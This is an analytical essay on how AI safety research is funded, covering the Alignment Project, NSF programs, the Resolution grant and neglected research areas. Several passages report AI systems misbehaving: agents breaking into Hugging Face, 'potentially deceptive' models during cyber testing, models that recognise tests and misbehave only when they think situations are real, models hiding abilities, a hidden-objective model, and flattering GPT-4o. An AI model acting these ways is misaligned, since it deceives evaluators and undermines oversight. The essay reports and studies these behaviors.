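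AISI is in a good position to find out, because it shortlisted 101 proposals for the Alignment Project and turned down 41 of them. Suppose it checked later and found that 80% of the funded teams had done the research they proposed, and that 60% of the rejected teams had done it with other money. If the two groups were equally good, three-quarters of the research that AISI paid for would have happened without it. The standard error of the 20-point difference would be

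√(0.8 × 0.2 / 60 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 41) ≈ 0.09

so even this small sample could just about detect an effect of that size. AISI would need to follow up the teams it rejected, which costs very little compared with £27 million.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Governments often announce funding for a topic to get more people to work on it. NIH, for example, sets aside $2 million to $3 million for projects on a narrow subject, such as brain tumors in children. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) explains how to estimate what a change of direction is worth to a scientist. Myers measured how similar the topic of each funding competition was to each scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied. If scientists pass up large sums for topics slightly outside their field, changing topic must be a serious burden to them.

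Paying scientists to change direction is expensive. One study estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million in return for a 30% change in the content of their work. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a fairly small change at an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding. The similarity between a scientist's existing work and the grant's topic mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists who won these grants published more on the chosen topic than equally good applicants who lost, but the difference faded after four to five years.

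No AI safety grant for a single academic project comes near $4 million. Grants were capped at $800,000 for NSF's Foundation projects, $1.5 million in AI Forge's first round, and £1 million at the Alignment Project. Applicants may well be rejected, which gives them even less reason to change direction. Judging by Myers's results, such programs should mostly attract people who already work close to the topic. This happened at NSF, where a call about safety drew mainly control theorists and experts in formal methods.

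The Alignment Project deliberately looked for people from other fields, and its awards show that a funder can attract them by finding parts of the alignment problem that fit their expertise, which is cheaper than paying them to set that expertise aside. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues, economists who study how rules and information affect people's incentives. They will apply the same theory to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test whether a training method that Silverstein helped develop makes the results of training more predictable.

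Changing research topics probably takes less time and money in AI than in medicine. A biologist may need new equipment and years of new training, while machine learning researchers use mostly the same software and methods across topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimates that even in medicine the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because they attract more productive scientists.

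A skeptic might add that the field has moved toward safety without much public steering. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and finds 438 on safety and reliability from universities and 255 from companies. These made up

438 ÷ 3,140 ≈ 14%

of the academic papers and

255 ÷ 1,272 ≈ 20%

of the corporate ones, so companies gave safety the larger share of their published work. But they concentrated on alignment and testing, and gave consistently low priority to risks that appear after release. A government that wants to change what the field studies would get more for its money by paying for what companies leave out.

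### Training researchers

Funding may steer students more easily than other researchers, because students have no established specialty to give up. A grant for interpretability research pays a student to spend several years learning the field, and the student keeps that knowledge after the grant ends. But the number of students is small. If each of NSF's first 11 safety projects supported two doctoral students, the round supported 22.

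The best evidence that grants matter for training comes from interruptions in funding. Tham (2020) studied NIH laboratories whose grants expired before NIH renewed them. Over the two years around the delay, these laboratories cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point. Most of the reduction was in payments to employees, though laboratories with other grants could limit the cuts. Late budgets and suspended grants at NSF could therefore drive away students and staff even if Congress eventually restores all the money.

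Many people trained on public grants go on to work for companies. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study in which 25% of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. One reason, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that Google spent $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory alone, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defense academic AI research. By 2024, companies produced 90% of notable AI models.

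The public still gets some benefit from these moves. A researcher who learned to find backdoors on an NSF grant may stop a company from releasing a vulnerable model, even if nobody outside the company hears about it. But the company gets the training for free, and it might have hired and trained the same person itself. To find out what its money achieved, NSF would need to know where the students go and where similar students go without a grant, but its award announcements list only projects and dollar amounts.

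### Shared tools and access

Public money can also pay once for tools and infrastructure that many laboratories would otherwise build separately, such as GARD's attack library, AISI's Inspect and the National Deep Inference Fabric.

METR's move to Inspect shows that such tools can be useful, but Inspect's contribution is only what it adds over the next best tool. Suppose Inspect saves 40 organizations six months of an engineer's time each, or 240 months in total. If a free tool from a company would have saved them five of those six months, Inspect's contribution is 40 months. The case for public money is stronger for the National Deep Inference Fabric, because it provides expensive computing as well as software, and few companies would run a model for outsiders who want to alter its activations.

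Giving government testers access to AI systems can also lead to fixes, as when CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent. A private security firm might have found the same flaws, so it is unclear from this example whether OpenAI needed the government to find them.

### The Resolution grant

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving made a grant that was much larger than any of the public ones for alignment research. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, that was NSF's partner in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that started the month before as Sequent and wants to find principled reasons to trust advanced AI systems and to automate much of the research. Resolution will get $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well it recruits and how much computing it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient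 Giving*. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet," according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

The Alignment Project's first round came to about $36 million at $1.33 to the pound. The base grant to Resolution is three times that, and the full amount is more than four times. Other private grants are also large compared with public programs. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, runs on $36 million from Coefficient Giving (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). FAR.AI has raised more than $30 million from several funders, some of it for work on adversarial robustness (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). Companies give outside researchers smaller amounts.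 The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced over $5 million for 11 grantees, including Apollo Research (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

| Grant or program | Source of money | Amount | Recipients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first awards | Public, with a philanthropic gift | $10.9m | 11 projects | $990,000 |
| Alignment Project, first round | Public, company and philanthropic | About $36m | About 60 projects | $600,000 |
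| AI Safety Fund, 11 grantees | Industry body's fund | Over $5m | 11 organizations | About $450,000 |
| FAR.AI | Several funders | Over $30m | One organization | Over $30m |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | $36m | One organization | $36m |
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $108m, plus $52m conditional | One organization | $108m to $160m |

Philanthropy can concentrate money in a way that public programs rarely do. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. If the base grant had to cover 60 people for three years, it would provide

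$108 million ÷ (60 × 3) = $600,000

per person per year, including computing. Resolution says it will pay well above the norms for nonprofits and academia, though it won't match the shares that leading AI companies offer.

Private philanthropy can move quickly. Resolution and Coefficient Giving went from their first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. The AI Security Institute scheduled its decisions on the Alignment Project for November 2025, nearly four months after the fund opened, and told successful applicants that it would pay them monthly in arrears. Much of the delay comes from reviewing applications to an open competition, which arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

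An open call is more likely to reach people a private funder does not know. *FAR.AI Grant Program* describes how FAR.AI distributes $12 million from Open Philanthropy to academics and independent researchers, including one who is building automated red-teaming tools. FAR.AI considers only people nominated by trusted experts, because it has too few staff to assess everyone else. This is a sensible way to save time, but a mathematician in a country with no AI safety researchers has little chance of being nominated. Public grants probably add most to the field by funding people philanthropists would miss.

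### Whether AISI lost a team or started one

Resolution also drew on AISI's staff. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, along with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project. Resolution says that more researchers from that team are joining. The other founders come from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn, and they say their experience of working with AISI was a main reason for joining forces.

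The three departures look like a loss for Britain. Three people are a small part of a technical staff of over 100, but they came from one small team and included its most senior scientist. The AI Security Institute doesn't explain why a similar fund is unlikely in 2026, and the departures may have nothing to do with it. In October it was advertising for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents within its alignment group and inviting interest from possible research directors, but the advertisement doesn't show whether the new person would replace someone who left.

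The result could still be good for the field. AISI gave its researchers a place to develop their ideas and meet collaborators, and they now have far more money to pursue those ideas. Resolution plans to publish most of its work openly, keep some staff in London, and give a small part of its grant to outside researchers. Britain would benefit from the research without paying for it, though it would have less say over the research questions.

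Resolution's effect on the field depends a lot on whether it adds researchers or only moves them from other organizations. Its founders admit that experienced people are scarce and that they may make the shortage worse, and for now they do not plan to train people who need substantial mentoring. One early team also seems to be moving researchers rather than adding them. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, names five initial members who will continue an existing line of research, although the team plans to take on interns and junior researchers later. If well-funded nonprofits keep hiring people trained by universities and public institutes, public money for students will become more important to those nonprofits.

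### Independence and conflicts of interest

Publicly paid testers show most clearly that they can be independent when they publish a report that embarrasses a company whose models they tested. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) covers such a report from August 2026, in which AISI described "novel and potentially deceptive" behavior by models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies help pay for the Alignment Project, and OpenAI's contribution had become public six months earlier.

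The published reports can't settle the matter, because outsiders don't know what a tester chose not to publish. A developer that dislikes a report could provide the next model late or allow fewer kinds of testing, without openly refusing access. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. AISI has also expanded a research partnership with Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models. The partnership may well improve AISI's research, but it gives AISI more to lose in a dispute. A legal right to test models would reduce this pressure much more than a larger budget would.

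Company contributions to a grant fund create a different problem. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company's $7.5 million, or £5.6 million, does not influence how AISI selects projects and only increases the number it can support. At the fund's average of £450,000, it would pay for about 12 projects. Several features of the fund support OpenAI's account:

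- The pool of proposals had already gone through expert review when OpenAI announced its grant.
- OpenAI's money is mixed with contributions from more than a dozen other funders.
- Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's grant.
- AISI used expert reviewers and a moderation board to assess the full proposals.

These safeguards work well for a single round. They are weaker if a fund depends on the same companies to pay for the next one, because applicants can guess which topics the donors would dislike without being told. Someone who wants to study whether OpenAI's safety claims are true might apply elsewhere. NSF went further in one respect by barring its private partners' employees from taking part in any proposal. A company could also commit money for several rounds in advance, so that it could not withdraw in response to an awkward result.

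Experts can also have conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, received one of the project's grants. This is not improper if Bengio had no part in the decision, and such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. But AISI's announcement of the awards mentions no rule for handling them, and publishing one would be easy.

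Philanthropic funding can also create conflicts of interest. Resolution decided to stay outside the AI companies partly because, as its founders put it, "We might need to yell." All its money now comes from one donor, and it hopes to add others, including the OpenAI Foundation and people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Stan puts the next wave of such giving at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two stock market listings. A nonprofit that exposed a serious danger in one of those companies' models could lower the value of its future donors' shares. AISI's budget comes from the Treasury, which has its own reasons to want a successful AI industry, but whose ability to pay the testers doesn't depend on a particular company's share price.

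## Which research areas receive too little money

A funder who wants to add to the field has to find important research that nobody else will fund. Funders can look for these gaps by counting papers and grants, asking experts, or comparing what companies publish with what the public needs. All three methods can miss real gaps or suggest gaps that don't exist.

### Counting papers and grants

Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on how papers are counted. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by Georgetown University's ETO research group, estimates that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety came out between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The group used a very broad definition and trained a model to apply it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used 216 keywords, with a language model to check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers,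 of which 2,874 matched only the safety keywords. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, built by following citations from about 350 papers, so it favors topics close to those in the starting set.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) is better for measuring growth because it covers the same ten conferences every year. The number of safety papers at these conferences rose from 34 (0.5% of accepted papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025.

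The three main machine learning conferences accepted about 2,300 safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. The model put 657 under interpretability, 298 under adversarial robustness and 286 under red-teaming, but only 55 under tests for dangerous capabilities, 45 under multi-agent safety and 9 under AI control. These counts understate the amount of research on control because much of it appears in reports and blog posts rather than conference papers.

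A subject can also look neglected because of which conferences are counted. *Whose Safety?* found that only 30 of 3,307 safety and ethics papers at four machine learning conferences focused on race. Most research on racial harm appears at three ethics conferences, where safety researchers seldom publish, so a funder who looked only at the machine learning conferences would greatly underestimate how much of it exists. The real problem may be that people who study racial harm rarely meet the people who build safety tests.

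Paper counts also ignore quality. The creator of the 4,000-paper database, a newcomer to the field, thinks most of the papers are not substantive and that academics write many of them to build a reputation. That is one person's impression, but it would be much less reasonable for a funder to assume that 657 papers all contribute equally to progress. Grant totals have the same weakness, and grants are often labelled more loosely than papers. The EU, for example, counted a project on turbulence as trustworthy AI.

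### Asking experts

The most detailed ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 research areas between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 did so. Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
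- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These were the top five:

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
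| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of its situation and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyberattack skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Three people's opinions put the top area first on importance. If one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, its average importance would have been 4.33 and its promise

4.33 × 4.25 ≈ 18.4

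which would have moved it from first place to sixth. The general pattern is more reliable than the order. Six of the top ten areas are about better tests for dangerous capabilities, while the theory of how networks learn came near the bottom.

The respondents were not neutral judges, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written the leading papers in each area, and people tend to believe in the subject they chose. All but one of the 53 respondents named at least one area as both important and tractable, which may reflect real research opportunities or researchers' preference for their own field. The published list was meant to include only areas that averaged at least 4 on both importance and tractability, but two of the 15 fall short on tractability. One of them, understanding the mechanisms of language models' reasoning, averaged only 3.50, and the report elsewhere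 describes it as an area that $10 million would not advance much.

A conference can gather more opinions, but it usually produces a longer list. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries. For *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, contributors met in May 2026 and commented on drafts, and the writers kept the points of broad agreement. This process is good at identifying ideas that almost nobody disputes but bad at finding valuable ones that only a few people understand. The 2026 document lists many priorities without estimating what any of them would cost, so a funder with $10 million could use it to justify almost any program.

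The document notes that some of the shortage lies outside research, a point that surveys of researchers tend to miss. Existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For sexual abuse images, the document describes the science as fairly mature and the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards, which another research grant would do little to change.

### What companies leave undone

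If companies will pay for a kind of research anyway, public money can go elsewhere. The IAPS report *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts them by title and abstract into 11 categories. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, mechanistic interpretability for 24%, robustness for 13% and safety evaluations for 11%. Multi-agent safety and control had no papers.

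Since companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also asked what each kind of work would do for a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, for example, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies hardly need a subsidy for it. The analysis left three areas with few papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

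- multi-agent safety
- safety by design, such as building systems with formal proofs about their behavior
- "model organisms," which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior and test remedies

*IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a forum discussion of the study, includes the good objection that control was left off the list, even though it also had zero papers and companies seemed to have little reason to pursue it. Assessing incentives requires judgment, and careful people can disagree. The percentages are also sensitive to small changes, because one paper is more than 1% of the sample.

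The larger problem is that the data end in July 2024, and an area that was neglected then may no longer be neglected two years later. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* used a larger sample, with 1,178 papers on risk and reliability from five companies and six universities, up to March 2025. The main gap it found, research on what happens after a product's release, is also more likely to last, because a company that studies harm to its own users may create evidence for a lawsuit against it.

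### When a small area deserves the next million

Even a correct list of neglected areas doesn't tell a funder where to put the next dollar. One common argument assumes that each doubling of an area's budget brings the same amount of progress, so that returns follow the logarithm of spending. Adding $1 million to an area that has $2 million then yields

ln(3/2) ≈ 0.405

and adding it to an area that has $50 million yields

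ln(51/50) ≈ 0.020

The larger area would have to matter about 20 times as much to justify the money.

This is a useful check on the habit of funding whatever is already popular, but it needs inputs that nobody has. The survey's ratings can't supply them. A 5 for importance means that a respondent strongly agreed with a statement, and it doesn't mean that the area matters five times as much as one with a 1. The budget must also include private money, which is often secret. If the area that seems to have $2 million also has $30 million inside companies, the next million yields

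ln(33/32) ≈ 0.031

and most of its advantage is gone. The formula also fails completely at zero, where it promises an infinite return on the first dollar, even in an area that has no money because it is hopeless.

Fixed costs can make small grants useless. Suppose researchers need a $5 million test site before they can run any experiments, and the area has $2 million. Another $1 million or $2 million would not be enough to start, so a funder should give $3 million or nothing. Several areas in the IAPS survey seem to have this problem. Respondents rated "access control and interface hardening," which includes keeping intruders away from a model, 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability at $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, multi-year programs for such work.

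When a research area has too few people, a grant may only move researchers from one employer to another, as Resolution's might. The area's budget then rises, but its output stays the same. In that case, the money should go to training, which will probably take several years to produce results.

### Known funding for the main candidates

Several areas come up repeatedly in the surveys, the paper counts and the research agendas. The ratings below are from O'Brien and colleagues, for the closest matching area where there is one:

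| Area | Importance / tractability | Known funding | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box access for outside evaluators | – | $9m from NSF, for open-weight models | Developers' consent |
| Tests that predict real behavior | 4.14 / 4.20 | $25m in philanthropic grants for agent benchmarks; €7m EU topic | Data on real use |
| Models that recognize tests | 4.75 / 4.25 | Part of a $40m philanthropic call | Access to internals |
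| Multi-agent risks | 4.57 / 4.00 | Joint fund of up to $10m; £50m from ARIA | Realistic test sites |
| Poisoned training data | 4.00 / 3.00 | Part of a €21.2m EU call; one of AI Forge's 15 challenges | Computing |
| Secure test environments | 4.57 / 3.43 | Unclear; usually part of a larger budget | Engineers |
| Public red-teaming | – | Unclear | Follow-up after each event |

These amounts can't be added up to get a total for the field, because some cover several subjects and others are upper limits on what a funder may spend.

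### Access for outside evaluators

The debate over white-box access is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs, which is compatible with that claim, and ends with the question of when auditors need more.

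It argues for starting with queries because stronger access brings more risk, such as a leak of the weights, and because a black-box test examines the system customers use. If an auditor fine-tunes a chatbot until it explains how to make a poison, the company can reply that no customer has that version. That is a reasonable defense for a closed model with good security, but it fails if someone steals the weights. It also fails for models that hide their abilities, because AISI's testers could reliably expose those abilities only by training the models further.

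By 2026 the debate had shifted to engineering. The *Singapore Consensus* of that year describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows closer scrutiny. Stephen Casper was one of its lead writers and also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so it does not independently confirm that paper. The 2024 paper's other co-authors included people who study or test models for a living, such as David Bau. But employees of several AI companies, who had good reason to object, also contributed to the *Singapore Consensus*.

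The document describes an ideal arrangement in which the evaluator can test the model without seeing or copying its weights, and the developer can't see which tests the evaluator runs. Hiding the tests is just as useful as protecting the weights, since a developer who knows the tests can prepare the model for them. Methods for building such a system exist, but someone has to build it, connect it to each company's computers, and decide which tests need which level of access. Public money could pay for all of this, though it would achieve most in a country that gives evaluators a legal right of access.

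### Tests that predict what a model will do

Benchmarks are more common than studies of whether they predict anything. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* reports a persistent gap between agents' benchmark scores and how reliably they do real work. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests did not detect that an update to GPT-4o had made it flatter users and affirm unhealthy behavior, including self-harm. A later analysis found that users of a ChatGPT forum were discussing emotional dependence on the chatbot nearly six months before the mainstream press covered the topic.

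In principle, researchers could study whether tests predict harm with a simple comparison. They would record the test scores of 20 models before release, count harmful incidents per million conversations afterward, and check whether the two are correlated. With 20 models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so a weak but useful test might appear worthless. Researchers would also need the companies' usage records, so funding for new benchmarks, which is fairly easy to find, doesn't fill this gap. Open Philanthropy offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for capability evaluations in 2025, and the IAPS respondents agreed unusually strongly that research on evaluation methods would be valuable. Several suggested borrowing from experimental psychology, where people have debated for a century whether tests measure what they are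 meant to.

Models that recognize tests make prediction harder still. When Apollo Research tested one of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models, the model so often remarked that it was in a test that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations that it believes are real and never in those it recognizes as tests, and suppose it recognizes 80% of tests. The testers will measure a rate of

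0.2 × 5% = 1%

which is a fifth of the true figure. They could correct for this if they knew the 80%, but a model does not always mention its suspicions.

Testers can make the tests more realistic, though the model's next version may recognize those as tests too. They can also examine the model's internals. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used white-box access to suppress internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being in a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Public funding has a special role here because a developer facing regulation can benefit when its model seems weaker than it is. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a reason companies may invest too little in finding hidden abilities. Sixteen respondents rated that subject, more than rated any other.

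### Many agents, and a fund for them

Failures between agents, one concern of ARIA's Scaling Trust program, can come from very simple rules. Imagine two online sellers whose pricing agents watch each other. One always charges 99.8% of its rival's price, and the other always charges 127% of the first one's. Each round multiplies the price by

0.998 × 1.27 ≈ 1.267

so a $20 book costs about $214 after ten rounds. Both agents work exactly as their owners intended. Two simple programs did almost the same thing on Amazon in 2011 and priced a biology book at more than $23 million. Nobody paid it, but the same pattern in a market for electricity or loans would do real damage.

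No single company is responsible for the safety of interacting AI agents, which helps explain why Delaney and colleagues found no papers on it. Funding has since become available through a fund of up to $10 million, which Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced in June. Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA are partners in the fund, and Google's philanthropic arm supports it. It covers test sites such as virtual marketplaces, research on how groups of agents behave, the systems agents use to identify and trust each other, and ways to monitor large numbers of agents.

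According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, researchers could apply for grants of up to $300,000, or of $300,000 to $1 million, over one to two years. The fund can therefore pay for ten projects at $1 million each, or 33 at $300,000 each. Applications were due on August 8, 2026, and the funders planned to announce the winners that autumn.

The foundation's justification is close to the public goods argument. It expects the market to solve some of these problems and others to "fall through the gaps." But only one of the partners, ARIA, is a public body, and another, Google DeepMind, sells AI agents. Google DeepMind has an obvious interest in customers trusting agents from many companies. That is probably good for research in this area, but less good for a researcher who wants to argue that such agents shouldn't handle money at all.

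Multi-agent safety no longer looks like an area without funders. It now has this fund, ARIA's much larger Scaling Trust program and an AI Forge challenge on groups of agents. A foundation that chose the area based on the 2024 paper count would be joining several other funders. There may still be room for more money, but the argument from logarithmic returns is considerably weaker than it was.

### Poisoned data and secure test environments

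The four IAPS respondents who rated the detection of poisoned data and modified models gave it an average of 4.00 for importance and 3.00 for tractability. The tractability score means they were, on average, neutral about whether $10 million would help. TrojAI's record with language models supports their caution. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program excluded attacks from its scope.

Part of the difficulty is cost. A researcher can test an attack on a finished model over a weekend, but to study poisoned training data properly someone must train models from the beginning, many times, with different amounts of poison. Take a model of 13 billion parameters, and assume the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens of text per parameter. One training run needs

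6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²²

operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion a second would take about 14,000 hours, which costs about $42,000 at $3 an hour. Thirty such runs would cost nearly $1.3 million, more than a whole NSF Foundation project, before anyone is paid. This is a case for one large grant over several small ones.

Research on resistance to poisoning, which keeps malicious material out of training data, is more attractive because it also helps researchers who study how to filter out dangerous material. Both groups need the same experiments on how data affects a finished model. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* calls careful filtering the safeguard that is hardest to remove from an open-weight model after release.

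Secure test environments also need more funding. They can protect secrets, so that an evaluator can't take the model's weights, or contain the model, so that an agent with hacking skills can't reach a real company during a test. These two jobs require different skills. AISI's "unsanctioned incident" in cyber testing shows that containment is a practical concern.

Testing organizations usually pay for containment out of their general budgets, which makes the spending hard to see and easy to postpone. Respondents rated confidential computing and isolation at 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability, a sign of high fixed costs. Public funding suits this work because a good containment environment is cheap to share once it exists, and few academics get promoted for building one. The work also requires people who can secure computer systems, and they have plenty of better-paid offers.

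Some US government funding for AI security in general still goes toward working out which research to fund. NSF's *EAGER* records a $250,000 grant to the National Academy of Sciences for a workshop and paper on a research agenda. The grant ended in August 2026, and the National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* lists the paper as in progress.

### Public red-teaming

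Companies hire red teams and pay rewards for reported flaws, but large public contests reach people whom no company would think to hire. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* reports that a 2025 contest produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. The number of separate flaws is smaller, because once a trick works, people repeat it with different wording.

A contest with good records can estimate something more useful, namely how many flaws nobody has found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one group of testers finds 40 distinct flaws, another finds 50, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

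40 × 50 / 10 = 200

The two groups found 80 between them, so about 120 remain. The true number is probably higher, since both groups tend to find the easy ones. Even so, an estimate that at least 120 remain tells a regulator more than a press release about 60,000 attacks.

Following up on an attack competition requires someone to sort the attacks into distinct flaws, check them, tell the developers, and return six months later to see which ones still work. Prize money is easier to raise than money for this follow-up, because companies have reason to sponsor the event and less reason to pay for a public list of flaws they never fixed. A public funder who wants to add something should therefore probably pay for the follow-up. Company support often looks like the offer in Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), in which the AI company gives people who study the safety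 of open-weight models up to $50,000 in credits for its own training service.

### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability does not look neglected by any count. It is the largest safety subject at the main conferences and made up nearly a quarter of the company papers that Delaney and colleagues found. People who want more money for it reply that the amount is small relative to the problem. If a model can recognize tests, its behavior in them is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and researchers may have only its internals left to examine. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

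In March 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is a good argument for giving researchers such access, but a weaker one for interpretability, because the successful teams also learned a lot by reading the training data.

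Critics of interpretability research mainly complain that it has produced many interesting discoveries but few tools. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that years of effort had brought little practical benefit, and that a large network may be too complicated to reduce to a list of readable mechanisms, much as nobody predicts the weather by tracking molecules.

Evidence from within the field supported their case. Sparse autoencoders, then the most popular method in mechanistic interpretability, rewrite a model's activations as a mixture of many features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that a person can recognize what each one means. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that these features were worse than an ordinary linear probe at detecting harmful requests, and it moved effort away from them. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has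 said the aim is to "achieve enough understanding to be (reliably) useful."

Simple interpretability tools have worked better than ambitious ones. Linear probes detected active backdoors in TrojAI's language models. In 2024, researchers found that a model's tendency to refuse requests depends largely on a single direction in its activations. By 2026, in an experiment described below, AI agents were using that result to make models more resistant to jailbreaks. Interpretability therefore has practical uses, but so far they have come mostly from crude measurements, and nobody has used a full account of a frontier model's reasoning to certify the model as safe.

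For a public funder, the logarithmic argument favors checking interpretability methods over a general call for interpretability proposals, which would add to a busy field that companies also fund. The IAPS respondents rated the validation and application of interpretability 4.38 for importance and 4.00 for tractability, making it more tractable in their view than the deeper goal of understanding how models reason. A call could require each team to compare its method with an alternative that needs little compute, such as a linear probe or a small amount of fine-tuning, and to report the result even if the alternative performs better.

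Such a rule would be unfair to basic science. The researchers who worked out how a small network does clock arithmetic would have failed it, because a pocket calculator does the same arithmetic better. Grants for that kind of work can be small, since it needs curiosity and modest models more than a supercomputer, and Delaney and colleagues consider universities especially well placed to do it. The funder should not expect a safety tool in three years, or allow anyone to promise one.

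### If AI agents do the research

These judgments all assume that skilled people are the scarcest resource. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested that assumption in August. Teams of five AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix one failure at a time, such as deception, flattery or giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and had about 30 minutes on one chip to apply it. A separate program then scored the trained model on several benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had dropped.

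The agents made progress on all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a benchmark they had not seen and to larger models. Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

The contest was not even. The humans had up to eight hours and one attempt, while the agents could try again and again, and their score was the best of about 150, which flatters it. Chen and colleagues say as much. The cost is still striking. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost

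5 × 48 × $4 = $960

and 150 half-hour training runs, at $3 per chip-hour, would add $225. Even if the scoring doubles the total, a professor could pay for it out of a travel budget.

Computing may become a larger share of what a grant must cover, except in research on small models, where it is already cheap. Failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days are harder to study because each attempt also takes days. An approach that depends on 150 attempts then becomes slow and expensive.

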